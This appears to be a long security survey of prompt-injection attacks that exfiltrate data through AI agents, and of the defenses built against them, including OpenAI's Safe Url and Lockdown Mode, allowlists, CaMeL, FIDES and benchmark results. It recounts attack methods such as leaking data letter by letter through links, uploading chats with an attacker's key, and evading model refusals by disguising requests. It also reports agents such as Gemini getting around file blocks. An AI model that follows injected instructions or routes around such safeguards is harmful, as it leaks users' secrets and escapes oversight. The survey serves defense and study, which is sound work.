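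Anthropic told Paul that it had already identified the problem internally, and did not pay him a reward. By mid-July 2026 it had stopped the tool from opening links found on the pages it fetches, so Claude can no longer follow links through a website. Claude can still choose among search results, so in principle an attacker who controlled several of them could learn a few bits of information, though extracting a whole name would be much harder.

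### OpenAI's rule: has anyone seen this address before?

OpenAI uses a different test, which relies on a crawler, a program that records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026). An address with a user's private data in it will normally fail the test because it did not exist before the conversation. If an address fails, ChatGPT tries another website or shows the user a warning.

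OpenAI thought a list of trusted sites was not enough because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, as Teams did in EchoLeak. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

Links that stand for letters remain a weakness here, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for one per letter and digit. An attacker with thousands of pages could assign one to each common word, and opening one of 1,000 possible pages reveals up to 10 bits. Rehberger proposes that ChatGPT refuse to open the same address twice in a session, or reuse a stored copy for a few minutes. An attacker with 36 pages could then receive each letter only once in that time. This would not have stopped Paul, whose links led to a new address at every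 step, but his attack would have worked only if OpenAI's crawler had already recorded all those addresses.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the protection Safe Url and adds that it covers pages opened in the Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research, which compiles long reports. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack in which a seemingly routine email about a company restructuring contained instructions for ChatGPT to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site. In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked for research on the day's emails.

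OpenAI says that filters usually miss messages of this kind, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie. It also says that most attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. If the model complies, Safe Url is supposed to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent out, and either block the request or show the user what it would send. When it shows the user, safety again depends on whether they read the warning.

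### Trusted places that attackers can use

An allowlist restricts a system to contacting the destinations on it. That works if the list is short and no attacker can receive anything at those destinations, but the second condition is easy to get wrong.

ForcedLeak, Noma Security's attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, became public in September 2025. The malicious instructions came in through a public form, as in the later SalesBleed attack. Salesforce let its pages load images only from approved domains. According to Willison, one of those domains had expired, so the researchers registered it and got the agent to send potential customers' email addresses to their server. Salesforce corrected the list and then added the filter for untrusted links that SalesBleed later got past.

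An approved domain can also be genuine and still accept data from strangers. In the autumn of 2025, Claude could run code in a sandbox whose default network setting nominally allowed only "package managers", the services from which programmers download libraries. It also allowed the address that software uses to access Anthropic's own models. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that this was dangerous because the service accepts file uploads and stores each one in the account whose key was sent with it. Rehberger's malicious document made Claude save the user's last conversation in a file and upload it with Rehberger's key, and the file appeared in his account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, over a million times as much as Paul later spelled out with links.

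The attack worked on the first try, but then Claude kept refusing, apparently because the visible key looked suspicious. Rehberger got past the refusals by surrounding the malicious code with harmless code.

He reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as outside the scope of its reward program, then confirmed on 30 October that this had been a mistake. He proposed fixing the flaw by letting the sandbox communicate only with the signed-in user's account. But in January, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that PromptArmor had used the same upload service against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's new agent for general office work, which sent the attacker the files it could access.

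According to dyb, another attack that year involved the same upload service. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes how the attack began with a link that filled in Claude's chat box for the user. The visible text was an ordinary prompt, but invisible text beside it contained the attacker's instructions.

In November 2025, PromptArmor demonstrated a theft of cloud credentials through Google's coding tool Antigravity. The tool's browser could open only approved domains, but the default list included a public site where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Programmers use the site for testing, but an attacker can also use it to collect stolen data. Antigravity's default settings also blocked Gemini from reading files that a project keeps out of its shared code. Programmers often store keys in these files, and Gemini got around the block by running a command that printed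 the file. Google already listed data theft through injection as a known issue that it was working on.

The Salesforce domain should not have been on any list, but Anthropic's service and the testing site had legitimate uses. A developer reviewing an allowlist therefore has to consider both whether a site is reputable and whether a stranger can open an account there, read its logs or buy its name. On a large service such as a code host or a file store, a stranger can nearly always do at least one of these, so approving a whole domain is too broad. The software would also have to check the account, as Rehberger proposed.

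Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets developers choose which domains it can contact and which types of request it can send. But allowing only requests that read pages would not have stopped Paul's attack, which used only those requests.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a setting that removes most of these exits together. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February, when it was available to organizations on plans such as ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI began to extend it to personal and small-business accounts on 4 June. With the setting on, ChatGPT changes as follows, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the feature:

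| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing window | No network access, even if the user wants to approve it |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis; the user can upload them |
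| Connected apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |

Browsing stored copies stops even the letter-by-letter method, as long as ChatGPT can't reach the live page. The attacker may still influence which page the model opens, but the request stays inside OpenAI's network and never reaches his server.

OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and says most users don't need it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, thought it looked really good because its restrictions don't depend on another AI system that an attacker could also fool. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users from a determined attacker. That seems fair, since Safe Url works by default but leaves open choices that Lockdown Mode removes.

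OpenAI says the setting does not stop injection, so malicious text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that no data will leave, and it lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. Memory stays on, so an instruction an attacker had already planted there could presumably keep slanting the answers.

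The setting has gaps that a user might not expect. It does not affect Codex's network access, even though a coding agent's context may contain both secrets and strangers' text. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, it does not switch off every connected app, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow any untrusted app, and not to let even a trusted app write anything unless they are sure an attacker won't see the result. That advice would have ruled out the public pull request in the GitHub attack.

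### Failures in the surrounding software

A rule that restricts outgoing data can fail if the program enforcing it has a bug. ReLeak included a way out of a sandbox that Microsoft had documented as closed, and two more cases became public in autumn 2026.

In October, Noma Labs disclosed SneakPeek, a flaw in Claude Code Desktop, Anthropic's coding agent for personal computers. The program shows web files in a preview pane with three protections, which block scripts, isolate the page, and filter what the page can load. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that the program processed files larger than 256 kilobytes differently, which let scripts run. The researchers also got past the filter that should have blocked access to local files.

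An attacker could hide a script in a public code project, inside a report that looks like the output of a testing tool. When a programmer asked Claude to review the report, the preview ran the script, which could read passwords and keys from the computer and send them elsewhere. The programmer saw no request for permission. Anthropic's first patch closed one way of reading files, but researchers found another, which a later version fixed. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10.

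SneakPeek worked without any injected instruction. When Claude opened the file, as the programmer had asked, the attacker's script leaked the keys, which would have happened even with a model that resisted every prompt injection.

The other case, from November, concerned Meta's Muse assistant. Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer on Meta's servers). A program called Sentinel monitors the traffic leaving it, and another component keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes how the security company NebuSec defeated both.

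1. The assistant exported a malicious web page as a document. It used the Chromium browser for this, and a flaw let the page run code on the virtual machine.
2. A weakness in the way Sentinel handled outgoing requests let the code send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. The code could also alter them.
3. Further flaws, in the machine's operating system, gave the researchers full control of it, including the protected credentials and unrestricted network access.

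The researchers did not reach other users' machines, so giving each user a separate machine limited the damage after the check on outgoing traffic failed. Meta fixed the flaws before publication, and nobody reported a real attack.

### Did the trifecta cause any of this?

Vendors were blocking ways for data to get out long before Willison named the trifecta in June 2025, as the 2023 fixes show and as he acknowledged in the same post. He described the practice and explained why it worked.

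Later documents could still show his influence. Some of them cite the trifecta, while others describe similar conditions without using the name:

| Document or product | Names the trifecta? | How it describes the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Agents Rule of Two (October 2025) | Yes | Three properties, widened to include harmful actions |
| Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) | Yes, with altered conditions | A model that understands language, tools, and private data |
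| Claude's web fetch tool (September 2025) | No | Untrusted input and sensitive data together, in a system that can open web pages |
| OpenAI's rule for links (January 2026) | No | Private data leaving inside an address |
| Lockdown Mode (February 2026) | No | The "final stage" of a theft, when data leaves |
| OpenAI's guidance on agent design (March 2026) | No | A "source" and a "sink" |

Anthropic's warning about its web fetch tool comes closest to showing that the trifecta influenced designers. The warning mentions two of the three conditions, the tool itself provides the third, and the wording appeared three months after Willison's post. But Anthropic could have reached the same warning from the leaks that Rehberger and others had been reporting for two years.

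OpenAI's terms, "source" and "sink," come from older work in security engineering. A source is a place where an attacker can influence a program, and a sink is an operation that becomes dangerous as a result. For an agent, the source might be a web page and the sink might be a request to another site. OpenAI presents this method as traditional, and its only footnote cites an April 2023 post by Rehberger.

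Engineers rarely credit the blog posts they have read, so a missing citation is weak evidence that the trifecta didn't influence them. People at Anthropic knew the phrase by August 2026, when Thariq Shihipar joked about "defeating" the trifecta. But that was eleven months after the web fetch rule, so the joke doesn't show what the rule's designers had in mind.

Willison has most clearly influenced how people explain the problem. Meta and Supabase used his trifecta to tell developers which combinations to avoid, and Rehberger, who had been finding these leaks since 2023, refers readers to it for an explanation of the underlying difficulty. For the outbound restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, researchers' repeated reports of how they got data out are a better-documented cause than the trifecta.

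## Can untrusted text be kept away from data and tools?

Restrictions on outgoing data don't stop an attacker from making an agent delete files or pay a false invoice. To prevent that, a designer must also separate untrusted text from the tools that can do damage. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, set out rules for a strict separation. A model that reads untrusted text must have no way to take an action an attacker could abuse. If private data might be in the same context, the model may contact only services that won't leak it and may not produce external links or images. He admitted that these rules seemed to exclude most of what people want from an assistant.

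Developers can get part of the way with simpler measures:

- Separate sessions, provided that nothing passes between them, including text the user pastes herself.
- Read-only access, which prevents deletions and purchases but not every leak.
- Narrow credentials, such as a key that opens only one project or one test database.
- Trusted sources only, so that the agent reads nothing a stranger could have written.

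An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only, and as "closed-world" if it doesn't reach outside systems. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests letting an agent freely use tools with both marks. A read-only tool that does reach outside systems would run only if everything in the request is public, and a destructive tool might always need the user's approval. But these rules depend on the server's developer marking each tool correctly.

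### The Jira ticket

Cursor's maker recommended using trusted sources in response to an attack in which a customer's email became a Jira ticket. Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published the attack on 1 August 2025. *AgentFlayer* describes how she ran Cursor in a mode that lets it act without asking the programmer each time. Cursor refused to act on a ticket that asked for API keys, but when she replaced the term with a harmless noun, it found a secret token in the project. It could then send the token in a web request or post it as a comment on the ticket. Some companies copy such comments back to the system that handles customers' emails.

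In a second test, a ticket led Cursor to cloud credentials stored outside the project, even though the External-File Protection setting was on. Simakov had switched off automatic running as a precaution, so Cursor prepared the request without sending it.

Cursor also advised users to review each MCP server before installing it and to keep a file listing what the agent should ignore. Zenity considers such a file helpful but not a guarantee.

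A programmer who reviewed Jira's server would have found nothing wrong. The danger came from a link that somebody else in the company had set up between the support mailbox and Jira. To know which tickets were safe, she would have needed a record of where each one came from.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison's Dual LLM pattern doesn't require the sources to be trustworthy. It uses two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The designer assumes an attacker may take control of the quarantined model at any time.

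Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email:

1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it, but does not show it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model outputs a command to have the quarantined model summarize VAR1.
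5. The controller puts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
6. The privileged model outputs a command to display VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

The privileged model has handled two names and has not seen any of the email. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort a text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

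He called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake in a later feature could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. The user might also paste in malicious text herself. An attacker who controls the summary can still try to persuade her to copy her data onto his website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a more basic weakness. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted instructions there, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The mail tool then runs as planned but sends the document to the attacker. As in agent data injection,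 the attacker only needs to supply a false value and doesn't have to add a step to the plan.

### CaMeL checks the values

The DeepMind paper "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025) proposes a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, traces this kind of labeling back to security research from the 1970s.

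The request about Bob would go roughly like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a program that gets the notes, has the quarantined model extract an address and a document name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The interpreter gets the notes and labels them with their source.
3. The quarantined model extracts the two values. The interpreter checks that one has the form of an email address, and gives both the label of the notes.
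4. The interpreter fetches the document and labels it with the people who may read it.
5. Before the mail tool runs, the interpreter applies the policy. If the recipient is a known contact who may read the document, it sends the email. If not, it blocks the email or asks the user.

The label alone doesn't expose the forgery, because Bob's real address and the attacker's would both come from the notes and have the same label. The interpreter needs other information to tell them apart, such as the user's list of contacts. If Bob has just changed his address, the user has to decide for herself whether the new one is real. An attacker could also change the document's name instead of the address, and Bob would then get the wrong file if he was allowed to read it.

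Willison called CaMeL the first defense he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it didn't depend on more AI to catch attacks. CaMeL may also help privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it, and the company that runs the privileged model would never receive the user's documents.

But somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this, along with the risk that tired users will approve everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about leaving them to users.

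### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work. Two teams with competing designs have since tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version finished 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

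Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policy checks off and on:

| Model | Tasks finished, checks off | Tasks finished, checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67 percent | 37.5 percent |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 71 percent | 37.5 percent |

With the checks on, every attack failed in the runs that finished, though many did not finish. The percentages are imprecise because the team ran only 16 banking tasks, three times each. Still, the drop in completed tasks clearly happened because many tasks require the agent to act on something it reads in an untrusted file, which the policies forbid.

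Even with the checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed runs, by my count from the team's results. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task didn't require. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments, for example, the program contains no step that sends money, and text in a payment record can't add one.

The policies stop five attacks in the benchmark at the loss of nearly half the finished tasks, but they are meant for the other 47 combinations, where the program already calls a tool that an attacker can misuse. A real attacker who knew the design would concentrate on those combinations. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so its results may understate how useful the policies are.

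### Six patterns for narrower agents

In June 2025 researchers from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other organizations published a set of designs for agents with limited jobs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that does harm. They describe six patterns, including Willison's and a general form of CaMeL:

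| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't handle requests its developers did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | Untrusted text can't add tool calls to a plan the model made beforehand | The agent can't change its plan after reading something; an attacker can still alter what it sends |
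| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task has to split into independent documents |
| Dual LLM | The model with the tools never reads untrusted text | More complexity; an attacker can still forge values |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text can't change a program the model wrote beforehand | The model has to foresee every case; an attacker can still alter the content |
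| Context-minimization | The user's own words leave the context before the model writes its answer | The answer can't draw on details that were only in those words |

The map-reduce pattern would help the recruiter whose software scores CVs. If a separate model reads each CV and returns only a score, a candidate who hides an instruction in his CV could still get himself an interview, but he couldn't lower anyone else's score.

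The last pattern defends against a different attacker, the user. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then removes the customer's message before the model presents the offers the query returned.

The patterns limit what a fooled model can do, and designers can combine them, but none makes the model harder to fool. An attack can also succeed when the plan is correct. In the paper's email example, the user has asked for a reply to a message from the attacker, so the plan correctly includes sending that reply. Instructions hidden in the attacker's message could make the model add private information to the reply in invisible characters, and the user might approve the draft without noticing.

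### FIDES hides only what it must

Microsoft researchers developed a system called FIDES, which also tracks labels but lets the planning model see more. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for who may read a piece of data and another for whether it is trustworthy. The second can also be a list of everyone who might have written the data. If the agent combines x and y into a new text, the labels combine too:

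readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

When an agent combines two sources, only people who could read both may read the result, and anyone who could write to either may have influenced it. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, whose agent replies to his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has sent a question. After the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read its reply, because only he was allowed to read both. The system therefore won't send the reply to Marco without approval. The same check also catches an agent's ordinary mistakes, as in this example, where no attacker is involved.

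FIDES stores a value out of the planning model's view only if the value's label is more restrictive than the current context's. The model can still read trusted fields, such as an email's date, while the body stays hidden.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent can't choose its next step without knowing what the emails contain. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering yes or no, then show that answer to the planning model. A separate query extracts the date and participants, which stay hidden until the calendar tool needs them. An attacker can still cause a false yes, but a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction to the planning model.

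Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks finished without an attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On the unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With policy checks, none succeeded, according to the researchers' own review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers judged these to be errors or harmless. The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so hiding values mainly helps the agent finish more work under the same checks.

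FIDES did badly on travel because GPT-4o often misused the hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the figure rose from 41 to 68 percent. A better model can't fix many of the banking failures, because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy blocked on purpose.

### FIDES reaches developers

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an example agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A malicious report contains an instruction to open a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The model follows the instruction and opens the file, which FIDES labels private. The tool that posts comments accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the post or asks the user to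 approve it. Another rule stops the agent from changing any file while it has untrusted text in its context.

Microsoft also worked with GitHub to label the results of GitHub's MCP server and add experimental checks to Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Its policy prevents an agent that has read both a public issue and a private repository from posting in public. This would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack. Microsoft says the rule prevents the agent from completing the lethal trifecta. An agent that works only on public or only on private repositories can continue without asking.

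This is the most substantial deployment of the idea in 2026, but developers have to turn it on, and it has gaps. The checks in Copilot CLI cover only some of GitHub's tools and no other supplier's servers. In Agent Framework, FIDES treats tool results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them. A security product should default to the opposite, and Microsoft has asked developers whether to change the default.

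GitHub's server labels everything in a public repository untrusted and everything in a private one trusted. These are sensible defaults, but the Jira case shows how they can fail. If a company automatically copied customers' emails into a private repository, the server would label a stranger's text as trusted, and every later check would rely on that label.

The labels can also restrict the agent more than necessary. Once an untrusted report enters the context, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report. The agent may then have to ask for approval repeatedly, which the labels were supposed to prevent.

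### Errors in the tracking

CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter tracking every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its rules for doing so. In one example, a program sets a public marker to "rich" and changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL never labels the marker as secret, even though its value now reveals something about the balance. The program can then leak that information by sending an email that depends on the marker. An attacker doesn't normally write the program, so the attack would require one that happened to have this structure.

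The team's alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents. A computer-checked proof shows that data labeled secret or untrusted can't influence results that are supposed to be free of it, unless the program explicitly makes an exception. The proof doesn't cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. The team's agent, Randori, first tests its program on artificial data, so that error messages containing real data can't influence how it rewrites the program.

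Randori completed 65 to 75 percent of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. This is the strongest result among CaMeL's successors because Randori combines a proof with a useful rate of task completion, though so far only on banking tasks and with some of CaMeL's policies.

In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori allows a program to declare in advance that it will trust certain data, and this program had to trust the file to complete the task. No label could distinguish the real bill from the false one, since both arrived in the same file. Without such exceptions, the attack failed, but the agent finished fewer tasks.

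A different error appears when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the result as untrusted, but then included it in a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

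The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 percent figure may understate the risk of using separate CaMeLs, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the researchers did.

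### Jobs that nobody can plan in advance

If the interpreter and the labels are correct, these designs can guarantee that untrusted text won't add a step to the plan and that data won't go where the policy forbids. They don't guarantee that a summary is true or that the policy is sensible. They work best when the agent can decide what to do before it reads anything from outside.

An email assistant can often keep untrusted text away from data and tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice and order of its actions should depend on untrusted mail, so it would lose little by following a fixed plan. But they don't expect general-purpose agents to offer reliable guarantees as long as those agents depend on current language models.

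A coding agent shows why. To repair a failing program, it has to read an error message before choosing its next command, and read the result before choosing another. A plan made in advance would have to include a step such as "do what the message recommends", which would let whoever wrote the message choose the command. In Garby and colleagues' tests, when the user asked CaMeL's planning model to follow a file's instructions precisely, it similarly wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the file. With the policy checks off, whoever wrote the file could then choose the tool.

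The planned commands may also be too powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker's text could still make it find confidential files and put them on a public network drive. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL's checks on agents that run commands, using five models, and found no clear improvement in security. *INFUSE* limits this result to its own adaptation, but it suggests that CaMeL's success on AgentDojo, where each tool has a narrow purpose, may not carry over to an agent with a command line.

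Some of the lost work may be recoverable. *APPA* (2026) gives an agent ways to continue after a check blocks a step. In its tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents finished between 64 and 91 percent of their tasks. But an agent can't recover from a block if its task is to follow instructions in untrusted text.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a further problem, because they must look at untrusted content to find out where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both CaMeL and FIDES to such agents. The FIDES version had a token overhead of 29.6 times, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL, because it consulted the planning model again at every step. Some attacks still worked, including an advertisement that imitated a cookie consent box. A second check, which examined the page's code, caught the simpler advertisements but missed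 one that also imitated the box in its code.

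## Do models and permission checks now stop enough attacks?

Suppliers have put few of these designs into ordinary products. They rely more on training the model to ignore injected instructions and on having a person or a classifier check risky actions before the agent takes them. Neither protection is guaranteed to work, so the value of each depends on how often it fails and whether an attacker can find those failures.

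### Benchmarks with fixed attacks

Researchers published two widely used benchmarks for agents in 2024. InjecAgent, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, has 1,054 test cases. In each one, a user's request leads the agent to call a tool, and the tool's result contains an attacker's instruction either to harm the user directly or to send out private data. The attack succeeds if the agent makes the tool calls the attacker wants. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4 succeeded in 24 percent of cases, and nearly twice as often when the researchers added a stock line telling the agent to put the attacker's instruction first.

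InjecAgent's tool results are prepared texts, so the agent never has to finish a realistic job. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, gives the agent a working simulation of an office, a bank, a travel service or a Slack workspace, and the agent's tool calls change its contents. The benchmark pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal for the same environment, for 629 combinations. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Both results matter because an agent could block every attack by refusing to do anything.

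AgentDojo was meant to be extended with new attacks, but many teams have tested their defenses only on the attacks it came with. A low attack success rate then shows only that a defense stops those particular texts, which its developers could read beforehand.

### Attackers who can try again

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 models from eight suppliers, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14, and participants had to make it buy a gun. They saw immediately whether an attack had worked, so they could revise it and try again.

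Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4 percent, succeeded. They got every model to commit every kind of violation. Attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions when participants typed them to the agent and 27.1 percent when participants placed them in material the agent read. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. Participants chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the agents resisted attacks typed by users much better than attacks in material they read.

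Gray Swan then reran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attack broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, and with ten attacks most models failed in nearly all of them. Because these attacks had all worked on some model before, the results show that successful attacks can be reused, but they don't measure how often an average attempt would succeed. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to fool.

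Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses instead of bare models. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. Their complaint was that developers had tested these defenses on old attacks, or with automated methods that took no account of the defense. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the particular defense. Their main automated method works as a loop:

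1. A language model proposes several versions of the malicious text.
2. The program tries each version on the defended agent.
3. It scores the results, using the defense's own confidence score if the attacker can see it.
4. It keeps the best versions and has the language model vary them, and the loop starts again.

The same defenses did far worse against this than in their developers' tests:

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
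|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1 percent | Over 95 percent |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2 percent | 96 percent |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate classifiers that look for injections | Near zero for most defenses in the study | Over 90 percent |
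| PIGuard | Another such classifier | Near zero for most defenses in the study | 71 percent |

A defense called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the untrusted text must have caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. The attack-search loop beat MELON 76 percent of the time without a description of how it works. When the researchers supplied one, the loop adapted by finding attacks that told the model not to make the malicious tool calls if it was only summarizing. These attacks worked 95 percent of the time.

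Over 500 participants in an online contest attacked a selection of the same defenses and together succeeded in every scenario, compared with 69 percent for the automated search. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked harmless. One text from the automated search presented the malicious action as a company rule about rescheduling meetings. A classifier can hardly flag such a text without also flagging ordinary office mail.

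These percentages overstate what a criminal could expect. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and often feedback that a stranger sending an email would not get. But an attacker can buy an account with the same assistant and practise on that. None of the 12 defenses was a system like CaMeL, which doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. The study is strong evidence against trusting a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks, including in later results, whoever publishes them.

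### What the system cards report

Suppliers describe their tests of a new model in a system card, and Anthropic's cards have contained the most detailed injection results since late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how that model, released in November 2025, performed on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92 percent.

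If attempts were independent, a success rate of 1 percent per attempt would grow to 63 percent over 100 attempts, and a rate of 4.7 percent would grow to 38 percent over ten attempts and 99 percent over 100. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded slightly less often than this at ten attempts and much less often at 100, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attempt works 9.4 percent of the time on half the targets and never on the other half. The average is still 4.7 percent, but 100 attempts will break nearly all of the weak half and none of the rest, so the overall success rate levels off at 50 percent. Such variation helps users whose agents are hard targets but does little for the rest, and nobody can tell users which group they are in.

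How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

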